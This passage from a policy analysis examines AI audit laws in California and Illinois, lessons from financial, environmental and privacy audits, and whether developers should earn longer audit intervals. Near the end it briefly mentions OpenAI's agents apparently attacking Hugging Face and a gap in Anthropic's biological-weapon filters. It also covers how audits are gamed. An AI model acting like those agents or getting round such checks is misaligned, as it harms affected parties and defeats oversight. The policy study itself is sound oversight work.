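Earlier drafts also gave developers a stronger reason to volunteer for assessment. Under the first, a certified developer would have had a defence if sued over harm from its model. Later, the certificate would only have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to disprove. Under the enacted law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Developers now gain less from an audit, but courts are also less likely to excuse a developer because it passed a poor one.

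AB 1405 covers any audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone in California must register before selling or carrying out such an audit, according to the law-firm analysis published by Mondaq. This presumably includes checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires, but probably not voluntary tests of whether a model deceives its users. Some evaluators might therefore never have to register.

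Registered auditors can't examine their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held significant responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Their reports must describe the limits of the audit and recommend remedies for any deficiencies. Auditors must keep the reports and supporting evidence for at least ten years. If the agency confirms that an auditor broke the rules, it can remove the firm from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

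The rule against self-review could complicate long placements inside AI companies. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, will help analyse and debug models during training, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If Goodfire later audited the controls it had helped improve, it would be judging some of its own work.

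### The executive order and the expert report

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. SB 813 had given the agency until January 2028 to write its rules for IVOs. The order requires them by 1 May 2027, and the agency must complete its main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. (Mondaq's article gives both May and December as the register deadline.) Illinois's audit requirement begins a month after the December deadline, so developers there could at least look for an auditor that California had vetted.

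The order also called for expert advice by 16 November on stronger laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the proposals the experts had to consider. One would place an IVO inside each frontier company to audit it regularly, and another would have outsiders verify the frameworks and risk assessments that companies file with the state. The others were an emergency shutdown mechanism and a broader definition of the incidents companies must report. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of these ideas came from the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

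The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with the state's emergency office and four outside advisers, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies AI regulation.

The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent checks during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continually and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an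 AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

These changes would fill several gaps in the table. California could read unredacted findings, and faster incident reports would help officials decide when to send someone in. The state could also shut down a model in an emergency, a far stronger response than an extra audit. However, continual assessment would make the date of any one audit less important, and a developer's good record might then affect how closely the IVO examined each area rather than how long it waited between audits.

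None of this is binding. The legislature could take up new bills from 7 December, but Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. He didn't mention compulsory audits in the remarks CalMatters quoted.

### Inspecting the auditors

The United States already has a body that inspects the auditors of public companies. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Accounting firms must register with the board to audit companies listed in the United States. The board writes auditing standards, inspects firms and can fine them or bar them from these audits. Fees from listed companies and securities brokers pay for most of its budget, so it doesn't depend on fees from the auditors it inspects.

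The law requires the board to inspect a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors select some of the firm's past audits and check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for their opinions. In 2023, inspectors found that the auditors had not gathered enough in about 46% of the audits reviewed. The share across all audits was probably lower, because inspectors choose many of the riskier ones. Even so, many firms with long experience and detailed standards were signing opinions without enough evidence.

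The board also gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly. If inspectors criticise a firm's quality controls, they keep that part of the report confidential for a year, and it stays confidential if the firm fixes the problems in that time. However, the firm's clients may then never learn what was wrong.

Auditors can game inspections too. Former PCAOB staff who had joined the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff reviewed and revised the records of some of those audits beforehand. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $50 million in 2019. Regulators who rely on secret inspection plans would have to prevent former officials from taking those plans to their next job.

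California's new laws provide for registration and discipline, but not for routine inspections like these. The Government Operations Agency can investigate alleged violations, but that depends on someone noticing a bad audit and reporting it. The developer is unlikely to complain about a lenient auditor, and the public will rarely see enough evidence to judge the audit.

A regulator of AI auditors would need a different inspection schedule from the PCAOB's. No AI auditor will have 100 frontier developers as clients, so under the PCAOB's threshold every auditor could go up to three years between inspections. In that time, a careless firm could complete three yearly audits of the same developer. For the first few years, the regulator could instead recheck part of every audit of a frontier developer, since there would be few such audits.

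Several people have proposed a standing body for this work. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that one-off standards would soon fall behind the technology and that a board should keep revising them. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum standards and more demanding ones, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The final law gave the work to an existing agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. That avoids the delay of setting up a commission, but a general government agency may find it harder to build specialist knowledge.

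### Who chooses and pays the auditor

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. An earlier experiment by Duflo and her colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), measured the effect of this incentive in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories already had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

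The reports were largely false. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors reported at most about one in eight of the violations. If each yearly audit had an independent one-in-eight chance of reporting a fault, a fault would go unreported for seven and a half years on average.

The researchers changed the auditors' incentives at a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate measurements. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

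The experiment introduced its main changes together, so it can't show exactly how much each one contributed. But audits were still yearly and still done by the same kind of private firm, so neither more frequent audits nor government auditors explain the improvement. AI auditors' work is also harder to recheck. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again the next day, but a second auditor may have no simple measurement for checking the first one's judgement about a company's safety culture.

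In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to return next year has to consider how the developer will react. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. METR doesn't take payment from developers, so the need for access alone can create this pressure.

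Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay AI evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. California's expert report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. With only three or four qualified organisations, the state could hardly assign them at random, but developers would no longer choose their own auditors.

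If a good audit could earn a longer interval, the developer would have an extra reason to prefer a lenient auditor, so how auditors are assigned would matter more. The regulator could reduce this risk by having a second auditor, whom the developer did not choose, recheck a sample of the evidence before extending the interval.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that companies assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that assessors may find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Independent payment wouldn't solve this, since a developer can give an auditor a requested document without explaining what it leaves out.

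### Facebook's two-yearly assessments

Facebook's privacy assessments show that a compulsory outside check can miss a major failure. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had misled users about their privacy. The order required Facebook to get an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

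Two years later, a researcher used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took the quiz and their friends, and passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that the data could have covered up to 87 million people. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper report in December 2015. PwC's next assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance. The scandal became widely known in March 2018.

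Most of the data collection took place during the previous assessment period, but Facebook discovered it and responded during this one. Two scheduled assessments therefore covered parts of the affair before it became a public scandal. A yearly schedule would have produced more reports, but there is little reason to think their conclusions would have differed.

The lawyer Megan Gray argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018) that the privacy assessments required by FTC orders were not ordinary audits, because the assessor could rely heavily on what management said about its own controls. Such an assessment is close to the lowest of the assurance levels Brundage and colleagues propose.

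In 2019, after one of the best-known failures of an outside assessment, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and changed the assessment. The FTC kept the main interval at two years and concentrated on the quality of the evidence and its own power over the assessor. The assessor now has to gather and test evidence independently, and can't rely mainly on management's statements. The assessor also reports every quarter to a committee of the company's board, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor.

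### Public or private auditors

Government auditors would avoid some of these problems because they wouldn't need a developer's fees or its invitation. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine audit regimes in other industries to work out who should examine advanced AI. They found that the best division of work between public and private bodies depends on how dangerous the product is, how sensitive the information is and how expensive a company's claims are to verify.

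For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. For example, a government laboratory can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons that a private firm may not be allowed to see. Private firms, overseen by the government, could carry out governance and security audits, which are already common in other industries, and tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs.

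Under this division, a private auditor could still conduct a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois. The decision to lengthen the interval would be harder to delegate, because it determines how much risk the public accepts between audits. A private firm might also fear losing the client if it recommended against an extension, or losing a fee if it recommended one.

Public bodies can lack independence too. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government that wants its companies to win a technological race may press its own inspectors to approve a model quickly. Fixed terms for senior officials and published reasons for each extension would make such pressure easier to resist or notice.

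Public auditing on this scale also needs many specialists. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety. The need for so many staff would add to the hiring difficulties that led Brundage and colleagues to prefer private auditors.

### The shortage of auditors

Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, and experience with people who understand frontier model safety. But it has no licence, register or disciplinary board for them, as James and Chase Malackowski point out in an opinion article in The Korea Times. They are right about this, though they founded an AI assurance company and would benefit from a larger profession.

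The Malackowskis see two main kinds of candidate for auditor. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written set of controls, but would have to add expertise in frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but mostly test models and have less experience of formal compliance work. The Malackowskis also argue that research relationships with developers would disqualify many evaluators. That may go too far, because the Act forbids financial interests, which a research partnership doesn't always create. A joint team could combine the skills, though every member would have to be independent.

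The same few organisations are already in demand at several companies. METR has a six-person team working at Anthropic and is also due to carry out two assessments at OpenAI, one of alignment and one of monitoring. If METR also became the auditor for Illinois, it might have to examine controls that it had already assessed or helped to improve.

To estimate the shortage roughly, suppose a thorough audit takes six specialists six months, or three years of one person's work. Auditing five developers every year would then take 15 full-time specialists, and auditing them every six months would take 30. Those numbers are small for an accounting firm but large for organisations the size of METR's team at Anthropic.

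Extensions would free up few people. If two of the five developers moved from a 12-month interval to 24 months, auditors would carry out an average of one fewer audit a year, saving the work of three specialists. But the regulator would need people with some of the same expertise to check the indicators, recheck the evidence and decide when to withdraw an extension. If that took three full-time officials, the extensions would save no specialist time.

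## Whether good performance should earn an AI developer a longer interval

No AI law or code lets a developer earn a longer wait between outside audits by performing well. None of the 2026 federal bills would either, and nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for it.

A few arrangements come close to rewarding good performance with a longer interval. The exemption from external testing in the EU's Code of Practice depends on the model, not the company's past conduct. The FRONTIER Act would let a verification organisation report less often on a developer with lower risks, within the Act's six-month limit. The internal auditors whom Gomez and colleagues describe visit some areas less often because they judge the risk there to be low, not because the last visit went well. Brundage and colleagues don't list a company's record among the factors that should set the timing. Anthropic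 doubled its own testing interval in 2024 just after missing a deadline.

### Why a regulator might offer one

Qualified auditors are scarce, so a regulator may want to send them where they will do the most good. Lando and Shavell argue in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* that concentrating enforcement on some people can be worthwhile even if those people are no more likely than others to break the law. One of their examples is a tax authority that audits people whose names begin with A to M more often than everyone else.

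Suppose a tax authority can audit 10% of taxpayers a year, and people report honestly only if they face at least a 20% chance of an audit. Spreading the audits evenly deters nobody, but concentrating them on half of the taxpayers, even a half chosen by surname, deters that half. A regulator with real evidence about who is riskier should do better still. However, a tax authority can tolerate some cheating in the other half, while an AI regulator can't leave half of the frontier developers undeterred.

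A regulator also learns less from each successive clean audit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's procedure for approving releases has a serious fault, and each audit has a 50% chance of finding such a fault if it exists. One clean audit lowers the chance of a fault to 11%, a second to 6% and a third to 3%. These figures assume that the procedure stays the same. If the company reorganises after the second audit, the chance may be close to 20% again.

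A regulator that audits less often could also make each audit more thorough. In *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on enforcement, Heyes (2000) describes his own model of firms that can pay to make themselves harder to inspect, for example by adding harmless equipment to waste inspectors' time. In the model, more frequent inspections encourage this spending, and the firm may end up polluting more. More thorough inspections discourage it, as long as they reduce what the firm gains from hiding. An AI developer could hide its decisions by making them over the phone instead of in writing. A regulator might therefore offer a longer interval in exchange for better access, such as access to the complete log of changes to models and safeguards.

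### Harrington's model

The prospect of a longer interval could also give developers a reason to comply. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington published a model of how this might work, to explain why American firms often obeyed pollution rules although inspectors seldom came and fines were small. Many states capped the fines, and Heyes quotes Harrington's view that severe but rare penalties might seem "capricious and unfair". Illinois has also capped its fines for AI developers.

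In the model as Gray and Shadbegian (2005) summarise it, the regulator sorts firms into a cooperative group, which it rarely inspects, and a non-cooperative group, which faces much heavier enforcement. If inspectors catch a firm in the cooperative group breaking the rules, it moves to the non-cooperative group. A firm that passes an inspection there has a chance of moving back.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students, who earned more if they kept their costs down. The students faced these terms:

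| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection in each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if an inspector finds a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Average fine per period for a constant violator | 10 | 150 |

In one version, complying cost 200 per period. A firm in the strict group that thought only about the current period would break the rules, because the average fine is just 150. A firm that looks further ahead also wants to get out of the strict group. It should comply there as long as the cost per period is no more than

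p₂F₂ + βp₂u(p₂F₂ − p₁F₁) / (1 − β(1 − p₁))

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of an inspection in the lenient and strict groups, and F₁ and F₂ are the fines. The symbol u is the chance that a firm moves back after passing an inspection, and β is how much the firm values money in the next period compared with money now (0.9 in the experiment). The first part of the formula is the average fine, and the second is the value of a chance to leave the strict group.

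If u is 90%, the limit is 352.5, so the firm will pay 200 to comply. If u is 10%, the limit is only 172.5, so the firm will break the rules. A good chance of lighter inspection therefore more than doubles the amount the firm will pay to comply, from 150 to 352.5, although the fines are the same.

The students' behavior changed in the same direction, but much less. In the strict group, they broke the rules in 49% of their decisions when u was 10%, and in 37% when it was 90%. In theory, the figures should have been 100% and 0%.

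A firm that returns to the lenient group faces an average fine of only 10, so if compliance costs it 200, it breaks the rules until an inspector catches it. The students did this in 89% of their decisions. In the long run, such a firm would spend about 69% of its time in the lenient group, breaking the rules throughout. The reward motivates firms only until they earn it, so it would not motivate an AI developer whose interval had just been extended.

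Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that dividing firms into lenient and strict groups has no advantage if the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time. The threat of being moved to the strict group doesn't affect a firm that never breaks the rules, so inspections and fines in the lenient group have to deter violations on their own. Friesen also proposes a cheaper scheme for regulators who will accept partial compliance. Regulators move firms into the strict group at random and let them out when they pass an inspection. They don't inspect the lenient group, so firms there break the rules freely. That might be tolerable with many small polluters, but not where one violation could contribute to a catastrophe.

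There is little evidence from real firms. Cason and Gangadharan cite research on American paper mills, which were inspected more often for three to six months after a violation, and on Canadian fuel storage sites, where inspections slightly deterred later violations. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for Harrington's puzzle, that the regulator overlooks some violations to win better compliance elsewhere. Good behaviour therefore does not prove that firms are trying to earn lighter inspection.

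The reward must also be large enough to influence the developer. Moving from a 12-month interval to a 24-month one would save the hypothetical developer $1 million a year in fees, which is a small sum for any company covered by the Illinois Act. The developer may care more about saving its engineers' time and avoiding the embarrassment of publicly losing an extension.

### Four objections and how far the replies go

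AI developers change too quickly for an old audit to be very informative. A regulator could therefore lengthen the interval only for audits of governance, such as board oversight and the power to stop a release, while auditors still review every major model. Gomez and colleagues support this division. They expect conclusions about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest and conclusions about governance slowest, with security and monitoring systems in between.

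But they also rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive, so this extension would save the least. A company can also have good governance on paper and bad technical controls. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it left known security flaws unrepaired and attackers exploited them. If a yearly technical audit found something similar at an AI developer, the regulator should bring the governance audit forward.

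Catastrophes are so rare that their absence proves little. By the 3/t rule, even ten years without an incident is compatible with an average of one every three years or so. A regulator can instead look at behavior that provides more evidence, such as whether the developer corrects audit findings on time. This can show that a developer is well run, but nobody knows how much less likely a well-run AI developer is to cause a catastrophe. Rezende and Wu's results suggest that even well-rated banks made worse loans when examiners came less often.

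The developer controls much of the evidence about its performance, and official records can make that performance look better than it is. Heyes warns that environmental agencies usually count a polluter as compliant until they show otherwise. He cites a 1979 estimate by Congress's audit office that only 3% of the sources officially classed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually complied. To avoid this, a regulator should make the developer prove that it qualifies for a longer interval, treat missing data as a reason to refuse, and have someone else recheck the evidence.

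Heyes describes theoretical work by Kaplow and Shavell in which self-reporting saves money because the regulator doesn't have to detect violations that firms disclose. A developer that would lose its extension for years after reporting an incident has another reason to stay silent, so it should be able to regain the extension sooner if it reports promptly.

Finally, there are too few large developers for longer intervals to save much. Even if two of five developers had their whole audit only every two years, running the scheme could take as many specialists as it freed. The best answer to this objection is to keep the total amount of auditing the same but change what auditors examine. They could spend less time on a good performer's governance and more looking for gaps in its filters and security, where faults can appear within days. That would be useful even with five developers, although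 a regulator could also make this change without treating it as a reward.

### An illustrative rule

Under one hypothetical rule, auditors would at first examine governance every 12 months, and a good record could lengthen that interval to 18 months and later to 24. They would examine security and safeguards every 12 months regardless of the record, and review every major model before its release or wide internal use.

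To get 18 months, the developer must show that, over its last two yearly audits:

- auditors recorded no serious findings, and it corrected all the others by the original deadline;
- auditors compared its complete log of changes with its approvals and found no unapproved material change;
- it reported every serious incident within 72 hours of discovering it; and
- a second auditor, chosen by the regulator, rechecked a sample of the evidence and found it accurate.

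These conditions are adapted from the European airline rule, but a correction made after the original deadline counts as late even if the regulator allowed more time. To get a 24-month interval, the developer must meet the same conditions again at its next governance audit and give the regulator a direct feed of data from its systems.

The interval returns to 12 months automatically if anyone discovers a serious incident, a missing safeguard or a false figure, or if the developer refuses an auditor access. It also does so when a new owner, chief executive or head of safety takes over. The next governance audit is then due 12 months after the last one or 60 days after the interval changes, whichever is later. After an incident or a missing safeguard, auditors also begin a short review within 30 days. A developer that reported the problem on time can apply for a longer interval again after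 one clean yearly audit, but a developer that hid it must first have three clean audits.

The table follows an invented developer for three years. The audit dates are the days on which auditors finish.

| Date | What happens | Next governance audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | The first full audit produces two minor findings, which the developer corrects by the June deadline | 1 March 2029 |
| 1 March 2029 | The second full audit produces no findings | 1 March 2030 |
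| 1 May 2029 | The second auditor confirms the evidence, and the regulator grants 18 months | 1 September 2030 |
| 10 October 2029 | Auditors finish reviewing a new flagship model before its release | 1 September 2030 |
| 1 March 2030 | Auditors examine security and safeguards and find no problems | 1 September 2030 |
| 1 September 2030 | The governance audit produces no findings | 1 March 2032 |
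| 1 November 2030 | After another recheck, the regulator grants 24 months | 1 September 2032 |
| 15 January 2031 | Staff discover that a filter has been off for some customers since June 2030, and report it the next day; the extension ends | 1 September 2031 |
| 10 February 2031 | Auditors begin a short review of the missing filter | 1 September 2031 |
| 1 March 2031 | Auditors finish the yearly examination of security and safeguards | 1 September 2031 |

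The 24-month extension lasted eleven weeks. The filter had already been off for more than four months when the regulator granted the extension, and neither the governance auditors nor the second auditor had noticed.

On a fixed yearly schedule, this developer would have had four governance audits by 1 March 2031, and under the rule it has three. If governance makes up a quarter of a $2 million audit, the rule saves $500,000 over three years, though the two rechecks could use up much of that.

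### The rule and the incidents of 2026

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had been through audits like these, so any test has to assume an audit record for them. If Anthropic had passed yearly audits in April 2024 and April 2025, and the regulator had needed two months to recheck the evidence, the regulator would have granted an 18-month interval in June 2025. The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapon filters had opened in May, after the period the evidence covered.

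A strict regulator might have refused a longer interval because Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had finished three days late. That decision would have been right only by luck, since the late tests were unrelated to the filters.

A regulator that had granted the extension would have withdrawn it in April 2026, when Anthropic discovered the gap. For about ten months, Anthropic's record would have looked good enough to keep the extension. But the extension would not have delayed an outside check of the filters, because the yearly safeguards audit would still have taken place in April 2026. If the extension had also covered safeguards, that audit would have moved to October, and the gap could have lasted 17 months if Anthropic's staff had not found it.

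Suppose OpenAI had clean audits in January 2025 and January 2026. In March 2026, the regulator would have granted an 18-month interval, moving the next governance audit from January to July 2027. It would have ended the extension by 20 July 2026, when OpenAI knew what its agents had done at Hugging Face, moving the governance audit back to January 2027. The short review would have had to begin by 19 August. METR actually started on 29 July, without any such rule.

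A fixed yearly schedule would not have put auditors inside OpenAI before the attack either, since their next visit would also have been in January 2027. The review before wide internal use had a better chance of catching the problem, if auditors had tested how the agents behaved in large groups.

On these assumptions, the regulator would have rewarded both companies with longer intervals shortly before or after something went seriously wrong. The extensions would have done little harm only because they left the checks on models and safeguards in place. A rule that lengthened the interval for the whole audit would have delayed those checks too.

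### Starting from six months

A regulator could also make six months the normal interval and let developers earn 12 months. The June 2026 draft in Congress also started at six months, but it gave developers no way to earn a longer interval. Under the square-root formula, a developer would still need to cut its faults by 75% to justify doubling the interval. But if the regulator doubled it by mistake, the longest wait would be one year instead of two.

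The reward would also be larger. At $2 million per audit, lengthening the interval from six months to 12 saves $2 million a year, twice as much as lengthening it from 12 to 24. In Harrington's model, a larger difference between strict and lenient treatment gives firms in the strict group a stronger reason to comply.

The two designs also differ in how they treat companies whose performance is uncertain. New developers have no record, and a regulator may be unable to verify an older company's data. A six-month base would mean auditing these companies twice a year until the evidence improved, while a 12-month base would put them on the same schedule as a company with an ordinary record.

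A 12-month maximum would also fit existing law better. Illinois's Act requires a yearly audit that assesses governance controls, so the state would have to amend it before a developer could go 18 or 24 months without one. Illinois could let developers choose more frequent audits, or accept a stricter federal rule, without amending the Act.

The main drawback is the work involved. By the earlier rough estimate, auditing five developers takes 15 full-time specialists with yearly audits and 30 with six-monthly ones. If three of the five earned a 12-month interval, the total would fall to 21, still more than if all five were audited yearly. And since a thorough audit takes months, a developer audited every six months might barely have time to correct the faults found before the next audit began.

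The extra visit could be much smaller than a full audit. Auditors could retest earlier corrections and examine whatever changed in the past six months. If the visit took one year of a specialist's work instead of three, the five developers would need 20 specialists at first, and 17 after three of them earned the longer interval.

With such visits, auditors would have been at Anthropic in October 2025, when the filters had been missing for five months. They might have found the gap if they had checked contractors' chats. But if Anthropic had already earned a 12-month interval, no auditors would have come that month. To reduce that risk, the regulator could borrow the random element of Friesen's scheme and each year randomly pick one developer with a 12-month interval for an extra visit. With three such developers, each would have a one-in-three chance of being picked every year, and the visit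 would require one more specialist.
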